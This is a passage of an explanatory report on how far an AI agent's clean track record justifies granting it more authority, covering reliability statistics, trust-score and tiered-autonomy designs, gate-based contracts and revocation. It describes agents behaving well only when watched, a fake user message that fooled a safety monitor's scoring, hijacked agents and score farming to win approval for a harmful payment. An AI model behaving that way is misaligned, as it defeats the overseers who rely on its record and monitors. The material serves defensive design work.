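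The assessors can see internal material such as source code and training data, but only as each evaluation requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. OpenAI also concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of assessors and considers the programme valuable, but says it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

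## How much a clean record proves

Even a complete and truthful log covers only past runs. If the sales director wants to give the report agent more freedom because of its record, she is relying on the fourth premise of the case for runtime evidence, that past behaviour predicts future behaviour well enough to justify granting authority. Whether it does depends on how many runs there were, what she knew before them and how closely the next run resembles them.

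### What n clean runs rule out

Assume that each run fails with the same unknown probability p, and that no run affects another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Under a high failure rate, a long clean record would be very lucky, so statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

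p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good for more than about 30 runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the director can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would complete 3,000 clean runs in about seven hours, but it could still average ten failures a day.

Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes a gate for agents' actions, use this bound in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) to criticise the rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough. Ten clean runs leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%. The agent's actual rate may be far lower, so 25.9% is not the chance that the eleventh run fails. It takes 59 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. Even an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a 99.3% chance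 of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

A company that tests many agents this way will also misjudge some. If 100 agents all failed slightly more often than the company tolerates, about five would pass by luck.

### An even chance of doing as well again

The director might prefer to know how likely the agent is to get through the next 300 runs. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before anyone sees the record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, chose a prior for an observer who knows almost nothing about a program. After any period without a failure, this observer should give the program only an even chance of running that long again without one.

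The same result holds, very nearly, for an agent's runs. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To find the chance that n more clean runs follow the first n, average the probability of 2n clean runs over all these rates, and divide by the average for n:

∫(1 − p)²ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is 301/601, or 50.1%. The chance that the next single run is clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean runs so far, which gives 99.7%. The director can therefore expect one more good report but has little reason to expect 300 more.

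The uniform prior is a poor description of anyone's beliefs, since it gives an untested agent a 50% chance of failing more than half the time. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own "ignorant" prior is unrealistic too, so they also worked out what a more realistic observer would have to believe before the test. To conclude from 1,000 clean hours that a program has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer must have thought the chance was nearly that high already. In one of their examples, the observer's estimate was 46% before the test and 50% after it.

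Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it takes to measure the reliability of such software by testing. At NASA, where they worked, a flight system might need a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. One copy of a system that just met this standard would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

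Few office agents need to be that reliable, but a company faces the same difficulty even with a much lower standard. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent fails less than once a year takes about three clean years, however many tasks it does each day. Its vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. A vendor with a thousand similar customers could collect three years of experience in about a day, if one customer's experience applied to another. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it does, because the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Customers also connect their agents to different tools and data.

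Simulation is another way to get more runs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper from two decades earlier and accepted that cheaper computing had made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software detects every failure. They also rejected others' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

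### What an advance assessment adds

An assessment made before deployment can supply the prior odds that the director's agent is sound. Suppose a sound agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a flawed one fails once in 100, and this agent is one or the other. The chance of 300 clean runs is 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.970 for a sound agent and 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 for a flawed one. The record therefore multiplies the prior odds by 0.970/0.049, or about 20.

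| Confidence that the agent is sound, before any runs | After 300 clean runs | Chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.058% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.016% |

In the first row, most of the remaining risk comes from the 5% chance that the agent is flawed, so the better assessment still cuts the risk by nearly three-quarters after 300 runs.

Raising the prior from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, as would about 220 clean runs. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day completes that many in half an hour, while one that writes a report each quarter takes 55 years. Advance assessment therefore matters most for agents that act rarely, because their records grow too slowly to replace it. A single failure divides the odds by 100, and it takes about 460 clean runs to make up for that.

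A 90% prior needs grounds of its own. If the only grounds are that the assessor has approved n agents and all were sound, (n + 1)/(n + 2) is a rough estimate of the probability that the next one will be too. Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to software development methods. Eight approved agents, all sound, would justify a prior of 9/10. But this assumes that the ninth agent resembles the other eight, and they consider such assumptions optimistic for software. Showing that the eight were sound also takes records of how they behaved in use.

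### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 99.4% depends heavily on the assumption that a flawed agent fails once in 100 runs. A flawed agent that failed once in 1,000 would complete 300 runs without a failure 74% of the time, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that an agent has no flaw. The director has no particular reason to choose one failure rate over the other.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks her for less. She states only how confident she is, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some target, ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim she wants to make. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on just two failure rates, as the sound-or-flawed calculation does. When the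 record is clean, one of the two is ε. The other lies just above p, the rate that she wants to rule out, because an agent that is only slightly unacceptable is the hardest kind to expose. Her confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the director starts out 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000, then 300 clean runs raise her confidence to only 92%. She would need about 830 clean runs to reach 95%. If her starting confidence were 50%, she would need about 3,270, and if it were 10%, about 5,710. The 3/n rule, which does not take prior confidence into account, requires about 3,000.

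Zhao and colleagues developed this version of the method for autonomous vehicles. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation used the classical method and found that a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. Under the newer version, a maker that is already 90% confident that its vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one that is 10% confident needs 476 million.

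The method doesn't establish that the maker's 90% prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop, if that system is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. But they call the problem of justifying strong enough priors for vehicles unsolved. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the maker has stated no belief about lower rates. The method also requires many more miles once people have died. With 43 deaths on the record, a maker with the 90% prior would need 79 billion miles to support a claim of being 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

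### What breaks the calculation

These formulas all treat the runs as independent. If the report agent produces ten versions of one report from the same data, they may all succeed or all fail, and 300 clean runs then amount to about 30 independent ones. In the sound-or-flawed calculation, 30 clean runs raise a 50% prior to 57%, compared with 95% for 300 independent runs. Counting steps instead of runs would be worse, because each step builds on the ones before it, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated runs, so an assessor who suspects correlation can allow for it.

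Runs can also depend on one another because an agent keeps what it has learned. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, each a try at one milestone, is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. OpenAI's agents, which left each other notes on a package server, were closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent does no better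 in deployment than it did from the testers' starting points, an assumption the test cannot check.

Changing the model or a tool interrupts the record. If the director is 80% confident that Tuesday's model is no worse than Monday's, then 99.4% confidence that Monday's was sound guarantees only about 79% confidence in Tuesday's. The guaranteed figure can't exceed the director's confidence in the comparison. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the same kind of judgement to apply a vehicle's clean record on winter roads to summer roads. Even a repair can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do.

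Easy tasks can make up most of a record. Suppose 290 of the agent's 300 runs used familiar websites and ten used sites that nobody had vetted. The overall bound on the failure rate is 1%, but the director has only ten clean runs on unvetted sites, so the agent's failure rate there could be as high as a quarter. She needs the second figure if the agent's next assignment is to research new competitors. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns machine learning in safety-relevant systems, keeps a separate failure probability for each type of situation. This avoids relying on the overall bound, but each type then needs enough runs of its own.

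The formulas also give every failure the same weight. If leaking the customer list would cost the company $10 million, 3,000 runs without a leak are still consistent with an expected loss of up to $10,000 per run. Taneja and Weber write that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable", and under their proposal an agent can never earn permission to take such actions unattended. A developer can estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for one to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of a set of test queries is to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolates from these probabilities to a much larger number of users. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling what users will ask.

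Finally, a run counts as clean if nobody noticed a failure in it. If the company's checks catch one failure in ten, a flawed agent that fails once in 100 runs will appear to fail once in 1,000, and 300 clean runs again raise a 50% prior only to 57%. Several of the incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months, during which those agents' records looked clean. Records can also be too vague. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record a failure without stating whether the vehicle's safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to use them cautiously. An agent's log could lead to the same error if it puts a misspelt customer name and a leaked customer list under the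 same heading.

Human review also complicates the count. If the director reads every email before it goes out and stops the bad ones, a run of good emails may reflect her review more than the agent's reliability. Taneja and Weber observe that such a record measures the failure rate under review, while a company that wants to remove the reviewer needs to know the rate without her. Counting each email she stopped as a failure helps, but she may have missed other bad emails, and no log will identify them.

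### A condition that has not yet come up

Suppose one report agent never leaks anything, and another behaves the same way until the company enters merger talks, when it sends the customer list to a stranger. The company has not held merger talks during any of the agent's 300 runs.

Both agents were certain to leak nothing in these runs, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the director's odds between the agents should not change. If she was 90% confident beforehand that she had the harmless agent, she should still be 90% confident, and another three million runs without merger talks would make no difference.

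A clean record is evidence against leaks set off by conditions that come up regularly. If one run in 100 had taken place during merger talks, the second agent would have had only a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without leaking. The director doesn't have to know what the condition is to conclude, by the 3/n rule, that whatever sets off a leak probably arises in fewer than 1% of runs like the ones she has seen.

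Future runs may differ from past ones, though, sometimes because of the record itself. If the director rewards 300 good reports by letting the agent make payments, she puts it in a situation that none of those reports tested. The record may also leave out how the agent behaves when unobserved. Some models already recognise tests and behave better in them, and an agent that behaved well only while watched would keep a perfect record for as long as people watched it.

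To tell the two agents apart, the company needs evidence that one is less likely to produce than the other. It could simulate the merger talks, with invented documents and a mail server that delivers nothing. This works if somebody thinks to test mergers and the agent treats the simulation as real. Testers who can't guess the condition can use software to vary the agent's inputs and keep the changes that bring it closer to a leak. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the software may not have tried the right inputs. Another customer's logs would help if that customer had used the same agent during a merger. Engineers can also check the harness's code for a rule that mentions mergers, but they can't check the model that way.

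The company can also have its mail server refuse every outside address, so that it matters less which agent it has. The evidence for such a control differs in kind from a track record, because engineers may be able to prove that a short program follows its rule for every possible input, including those it has never received. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that proofs and good engineering practice bear on the chance that software has no faults at all, and software without faults does not fail when conditions change.

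They didn't regard proof as certainty, because people and tools make mistakes in proofs, and because a proof concerns a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They also complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For a rule about email addresses, the description is short enough for people to check. For the report agent itself, somebody would first have to write down, in a formal language, everything the director would and wouldn't want it to do.

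## Turning evidence into authority

After 300 good reports, the sales director might want her agent to pay suppliers too. She can decide that herself, or the company can write a rule that grants permissions based on evidence of an agent's behaviour. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, holds that an agent must earn trust through demonstrated behaviour. The difficulty is specifying which permissions a given record justifies.

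Designers have proposed three kinds of rules. With a trust score, the system condenses the record into one number and allows an action if the number is high enough. Graded autonomy assigns each agent to a level with set permissions and moves the agent up or down. A contract lists the evidence required for each kind of action and blocks the action if any of it is missing. Many systems use a trust score to choose an agent's level.

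### Slow to grant, quick to withdraw

The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, is one such combination. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, calculate a readiness score at regular intervals:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T is trust in the agent, S is how stable its operation is, and R is the risk of its current situation, each between 0 and 1. The score maps to one of six levels, 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80.

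An agent with a T of 0.8, an S of 0.8 and an R of 0.2 scores 0.60, which puts it on level 3. To reach level 4, it must score at least 0.70 (the boundary plus a margin of 0.05) three times in a row. But if its score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, TRAP immediately demotes it to the level that the new score supports. A sudden fall to 0.32 would take it straight to level 1. Demoting agents faster than promoting them makes sense if leaving authority with a failing agent does more harm than making a sound one wait.

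Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with four other policies on the same 100 simulated traces. Each trace gives values for T, S and R over 100 intervals, with the agent's condition worsening suddenly at interval 40 and starting to recover at interval 60. The static policy keeps authority at its starting level. The trust-only and risk-only policies apply TRAP's rule to a single signal. The symmetric policy uses the full score but cuts authority as slowly as it grants it.

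| Policy | Intervals until the first cut | Intervals until the first promotion in recovery | Excess authority after a sudden decline | Excess authority when the decline takes 10 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No cuts | No promotions | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Trust-only | 0 | 15.1 | – | – |
| Risk-only | 0 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.1 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 18.2 |

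These are averages. Excess authority is the number of the 20 intervals before recovery in which the agent's level was higher than its score supported. The table omits it for the two single-signal policies because they use a different number, so the comparison would be unfair.

TRAP almost eliminates excess authority after a sudden decline in the agent's condition. The risk-only policy restores authority fastest, but 24% of its promotions happen while the agent is still in poor condition, because the risk readings fluctuate between intervals.

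TRAP's first promotion comes 37.5% sooner than the symmetric policy's, but this figure overstates its advantage. TRAP can demote an agent further, and an agent at a lower level needs a lower score for its first promotion. In 65 of the 99 traces where both policies promoted the agent during recovery, the promotions came at the same time. More of TRAP's promotions than the symmetric policy's also came while trust was still below 0.60.

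The last column shows a serious weakness. TRAP responds to how fast the score falls, regardless of how low it is. An agent whose score fell from 0.60 by 0.05 per interval would still be on level 3 when the score reached zero after 12 intervals. When Shihab and colleagues spread the decline over 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP didn't cut authority on any trace. They suggest adding a second trigger for low scores but have not tested one.

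An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a hypothetical agent whose behavior drifts gradually. Six weeks after deployment, it relies more on unapproved search services, expresses certainty about ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence, although its credentials have remained valid throughout.

Under TRAP, two agents in the same condition can also hold very different authority. In one example, both score 0.536, but their histories put one on level 0 and the other on level 3. Earned authority is supposed to depend on history, but this means an auditor can't infer an agent's present condition from its level. TRAP's settings also prevent any agent from earning the top level, because promotion to level 5 takes a score of 0.85 and an agent with perfect readings scores only 0.80.

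Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds without calibrating them. Their signals come from one simulator and one random sequence, they ran no actual agent, and their levels grant no permissions. The experiment is good evidence of how the rule responds to a given set of readings, but a company can't use it to judge whether the rule would prevent any harm.

### A vendor's levels

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes a design, built around AWS products, that attaches permissions to levels. It reports no measured results. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

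| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

An agent that scored zero on safety and full marks on everything else would total 80 and qualify as "trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total. It also caps the safety score according to how often people reject the agent's proposals, so if they reject 30%, the score can be no higher than 70.

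Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To be promoted, its score must stay five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. A company could reasonably ask for both probation and tests, since tests can cover dangerous situations that an agent on probation never meets.

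Fifty actions is very little evidence. If each promotion takes a fresh window, an agent could rise from probation to full autonomy in 150 actions, which takes three minutes at 3,000 calls an hour. Even after 150 actions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. An agent on probation can only read and list, so it gets write access based on a record of reading. The supervised tier partly makes up for these weaknesses, because people check the riskiest of the new actions.

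### What a single number hides

Zabolotnii cites an example from an evaluation vendor's introductory documentation, in which a system quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. Suppose the system assigns an 85% probability that a message is asking for someone's credentials. That risk has a weight of 0.45, so by itself it adds only 0.38 to the sum, and the message gets through, much as the hijacked report agent's email did.

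A summed risk score can also hide missing or stale evidence. A check that never ran adds nothing to the score, just like a check that ran and found nothing, unless someone has programmed the system to tell them apart. A score of 0.9 also looks the same whether the observations behind it come from this morning or from last month's model.

An attacker may be able to influence the score too. In one research deployment that Zabolotnii cites, a language model scored each tool call for danger, and the system stopped any call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When red-teamers added a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold.

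Zabolotnii's alternative, the runtime assurance contract, builds on the rule that every applicable check must pass. Its mandatory checks, called gates, can also return "unknown", which blocks the action just as a failure does. The gates cover the following:

- whether the action is within bounds or has the required approval
- whether the information behind it is fresh and traceable
- whether the evidence record is complete
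- whether this component, in this version, is eligible for this task
- whether a qualified reviewer can respond in time
- whether any earlier failure remains unresolved

The contract also determines what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent drafts a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The draft fails the gate for fresh information, so the contract requires a retry, and the agent fetches the current list. Each retry uses part of a fixed budget. Once it runs out, the agent can only ask a person, wait or stop.

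The order also needs a clinician's approval, so the contract checks whether someone with the right credentials can review it before the deadline, given the length of the queue. If not, the order waits or stops. A missed deadline never counts as approval, and a problem sent to a person stays open until that person resolves it or takes responsibility for it. After the clinician approves, the contract checks the gates once more before releasing the order. A rule like this would help a director with 40 requests a day, because it accounts for her limited attention.

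### What the contract's tests found

Zabolotnii tested the gates on 174 file changes proposed by a coding agent, half of which contained a planted fault. With the vendor's example settings, the weighted score let through 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The gates let through none of the 63. They missed seven of the 24 at first, but none after Zabolotnii improved the checks.

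The score did so badly mainly because of its threshold. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings, a weighted score makes the same decisions as the gates if its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, for example, a threshold of 0.25 lets any single warning block the action, however good the other readings are. A score retuned this way matched the gates on all 174 cases. On the cases that another vendor's model wrote blind, it missed the same 35 faults as the gates.

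Besides the gates, the contract tracks versions, approvals and reviewers. The full contract made the expected decision in all 18 hand-written scenarios. A simpler version that checked only the current state of the gates did so in 12, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available did so in 16. Zabolotnii wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the test mostly checks that the contract works as specified.

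In a later test, two AI judges labelled each of 72 attempts to merge code. The contract matched every label, but so did a separately written system with the same capabilities, so there is no evidence that the contract is better than another system that tracks approvals and changes equally well. All the cases were synthetic, and none of the tests measured how much legitimate work a company would lose to delays.

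### Five hundred lookups and one payment

Suppose an accounts agent completes 500 harmless lookups and then asks to pay $50,000 to a new supplier. Building up a good score through easy actions and then using it to get a harmful one approved is called score farming. The agent may not have planned this. If a malicious invoice hijacked it after its last lookup, the attacker is exploiting a score that the agent earned legitimately.

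With 500 successes out of 500, the agent's average score is 100%. If the company requires 95%, the payment goes through. Even if the system counted the payment request itself as a failure, the average would still be 500/501, or 99.8%.

If each kind of action had its own score, this would count as the agent's first payment. With no earlier payments, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives only a 1/2 chance of a good payment, so the system asks a person. But the agent could inflate this score with small payments. Fifty good payments of $10 would raise it to 51/52, or about 98%. The company could keep separate scores for large payments and for payments to new suppliers, but each narrower category would gather evidence more slowly.

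A fixed ceiling applies regardless of the agent's record. For example, if every payment above $1,000 needs a person's approval, the system holds a $50,000 payment no matter what the agent has done before.

| Request | Averaged score | Score per kind of action | Ceiling of $1,000 per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 after 500 lookups | Allow | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| $50,000 after 500 lookups and 50 payments of $10 | Allow | Allow | Ask a person |
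| Fifty payments of $1,000 in a day, after the same record | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The last row shows that the company needs a limit on total payments as well as the ceiling. With a daily limit of $2,000, a hijacked agent could cost the company at most $2,000 a day until somebody noticed. Within these limits, a record of good payments is a sensible reason to require fewer approvals. AWS's design could enforce the ceiling as long as the company kept a rule forbidding payments above it at every tier, because a rule that forbids an action overrides any number of rules that permit it.

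Another defence is to give high-stakes actions more weight. *IPEK* (2026) does this for networks of vehicles that report road events to one another. A vehicle's trust drops from 0.8 to 0.265 if it lies once about a high-stakes event. To get back to 0.8, it needs nine correct reports about high-stakes events or 43 about low-stakes ones. Forty-three reports may take a car some time, but an agent that makes 3,000 calls an hour could complete 43 lookups in under a minute. Weighting therefore gives little protection when an agent can perform harmless actions quickly.

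Agents can also fall for farming, because they may check a teammate less once it has a good record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models cut their checks on such a teammate by roughly 60% to 85%, compared with the same models without memory. After a failure, their trust returned more slowly than it had first formed. But models that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff, in which more trust between agents improved task success but exposed more sensitive information. AWS's design limits the damage by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, much like Tripathi and colleagues' rule for tools.

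### What should reset earned authority

A new model, prompt, tool or data source should reset the authority that depended on the old one. AWS runs a fresh set of tests whenever someone changes an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. Passing shows that the new version is fit to start work, but the old version's record still doesn't apply to it. If the accounts agent gets a new model, a person should go back to approving its payments, but the agent could keep its lookup access if a gateway limits what it can read.

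A supplier's unannounced update to a rented model would not trigger those tests, because nothing in the customer's configuration has changed. AWS also inserts artificial tasks, whose correct tool calls are known, into a small share of live traffic, which might reveal such an update. A marked change in behaviour should reset an agent's authority even when nobody can find the cause, as with the agent in O'Reilly's example. To catch gradual change, the company has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour during the period in which it earned its authority. If the company compares each week only with the week before, six weeks of drift can look like a series of small fluctuations.

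After a failure, time and good behaviour aren't enough to justify restoring an agent's authority. If a badly written prompt caused the accounts agent to pay the wrong supplier, 50 successful lookups don't fix the prompt. When an agent falls below the safety floor, AWS's system demotes it and restores the last known stable version, which helps if a recent change introduced the fault. If the fault is older, the restored version has it too, so somebody needs to find the cause before the agent starts to regain authority.

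### How fast a company can take it back

AWS's gateway looks up an agent's tier at every call, so a demotion takes effect at the next call. Its emergency stop is a single policy that denies everything, and AWS says it typically becomes active within seconds. If that took five seconds, an agent making 3,000 calls an hour could still make about four payments before the stop took effect.

Discovering the problem usually takes much longer than revoking the authority, as it did in the incidents of 2026. Revoking authority at the gateway also doesn't invalidate passwords the agent has copied, close accounts it has created elsewhere or return money it has already sent. A company that lets agents earn the right to make payments should ask its bank how long it has to recall a payment, and set the ceiling accordingly.

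### Who answers for a wrong grant

A company that promotes a clerk too early can discipline or retrain the clerk, and the clerk knows this. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents have no professional responsibility of their own, don't care about careers or reputations, and don't face penalties as people do. Demoting an agent limits what it can do next, but doesn't hold anyone accountable for the $50,000.

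Automatic promotion still depends on human decisions, though it can look as if nobody decided. People chose the weights, the 50-action window and the threshold, and agreed that lookups should count towards payments. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template, and a company that adopts them unchanged has still made a choice. Zabolotnii's contract requires a named accountable role and an owner for the safe fallback. Promotions should have the same accountability, and each should be recorded with who approved the rule, what evidence the agent had, which version qualified and when the grant expires.

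The person who approved the rule should answer for whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not for how each payment turned out. If the finance manager let an agent pay up to $1,000 after months of supervised payments, and one payment went wrong, she may not be at fault. If she treated 500 lookups as evidence about payments, she made a bad decision even if every payment so far has been correct.
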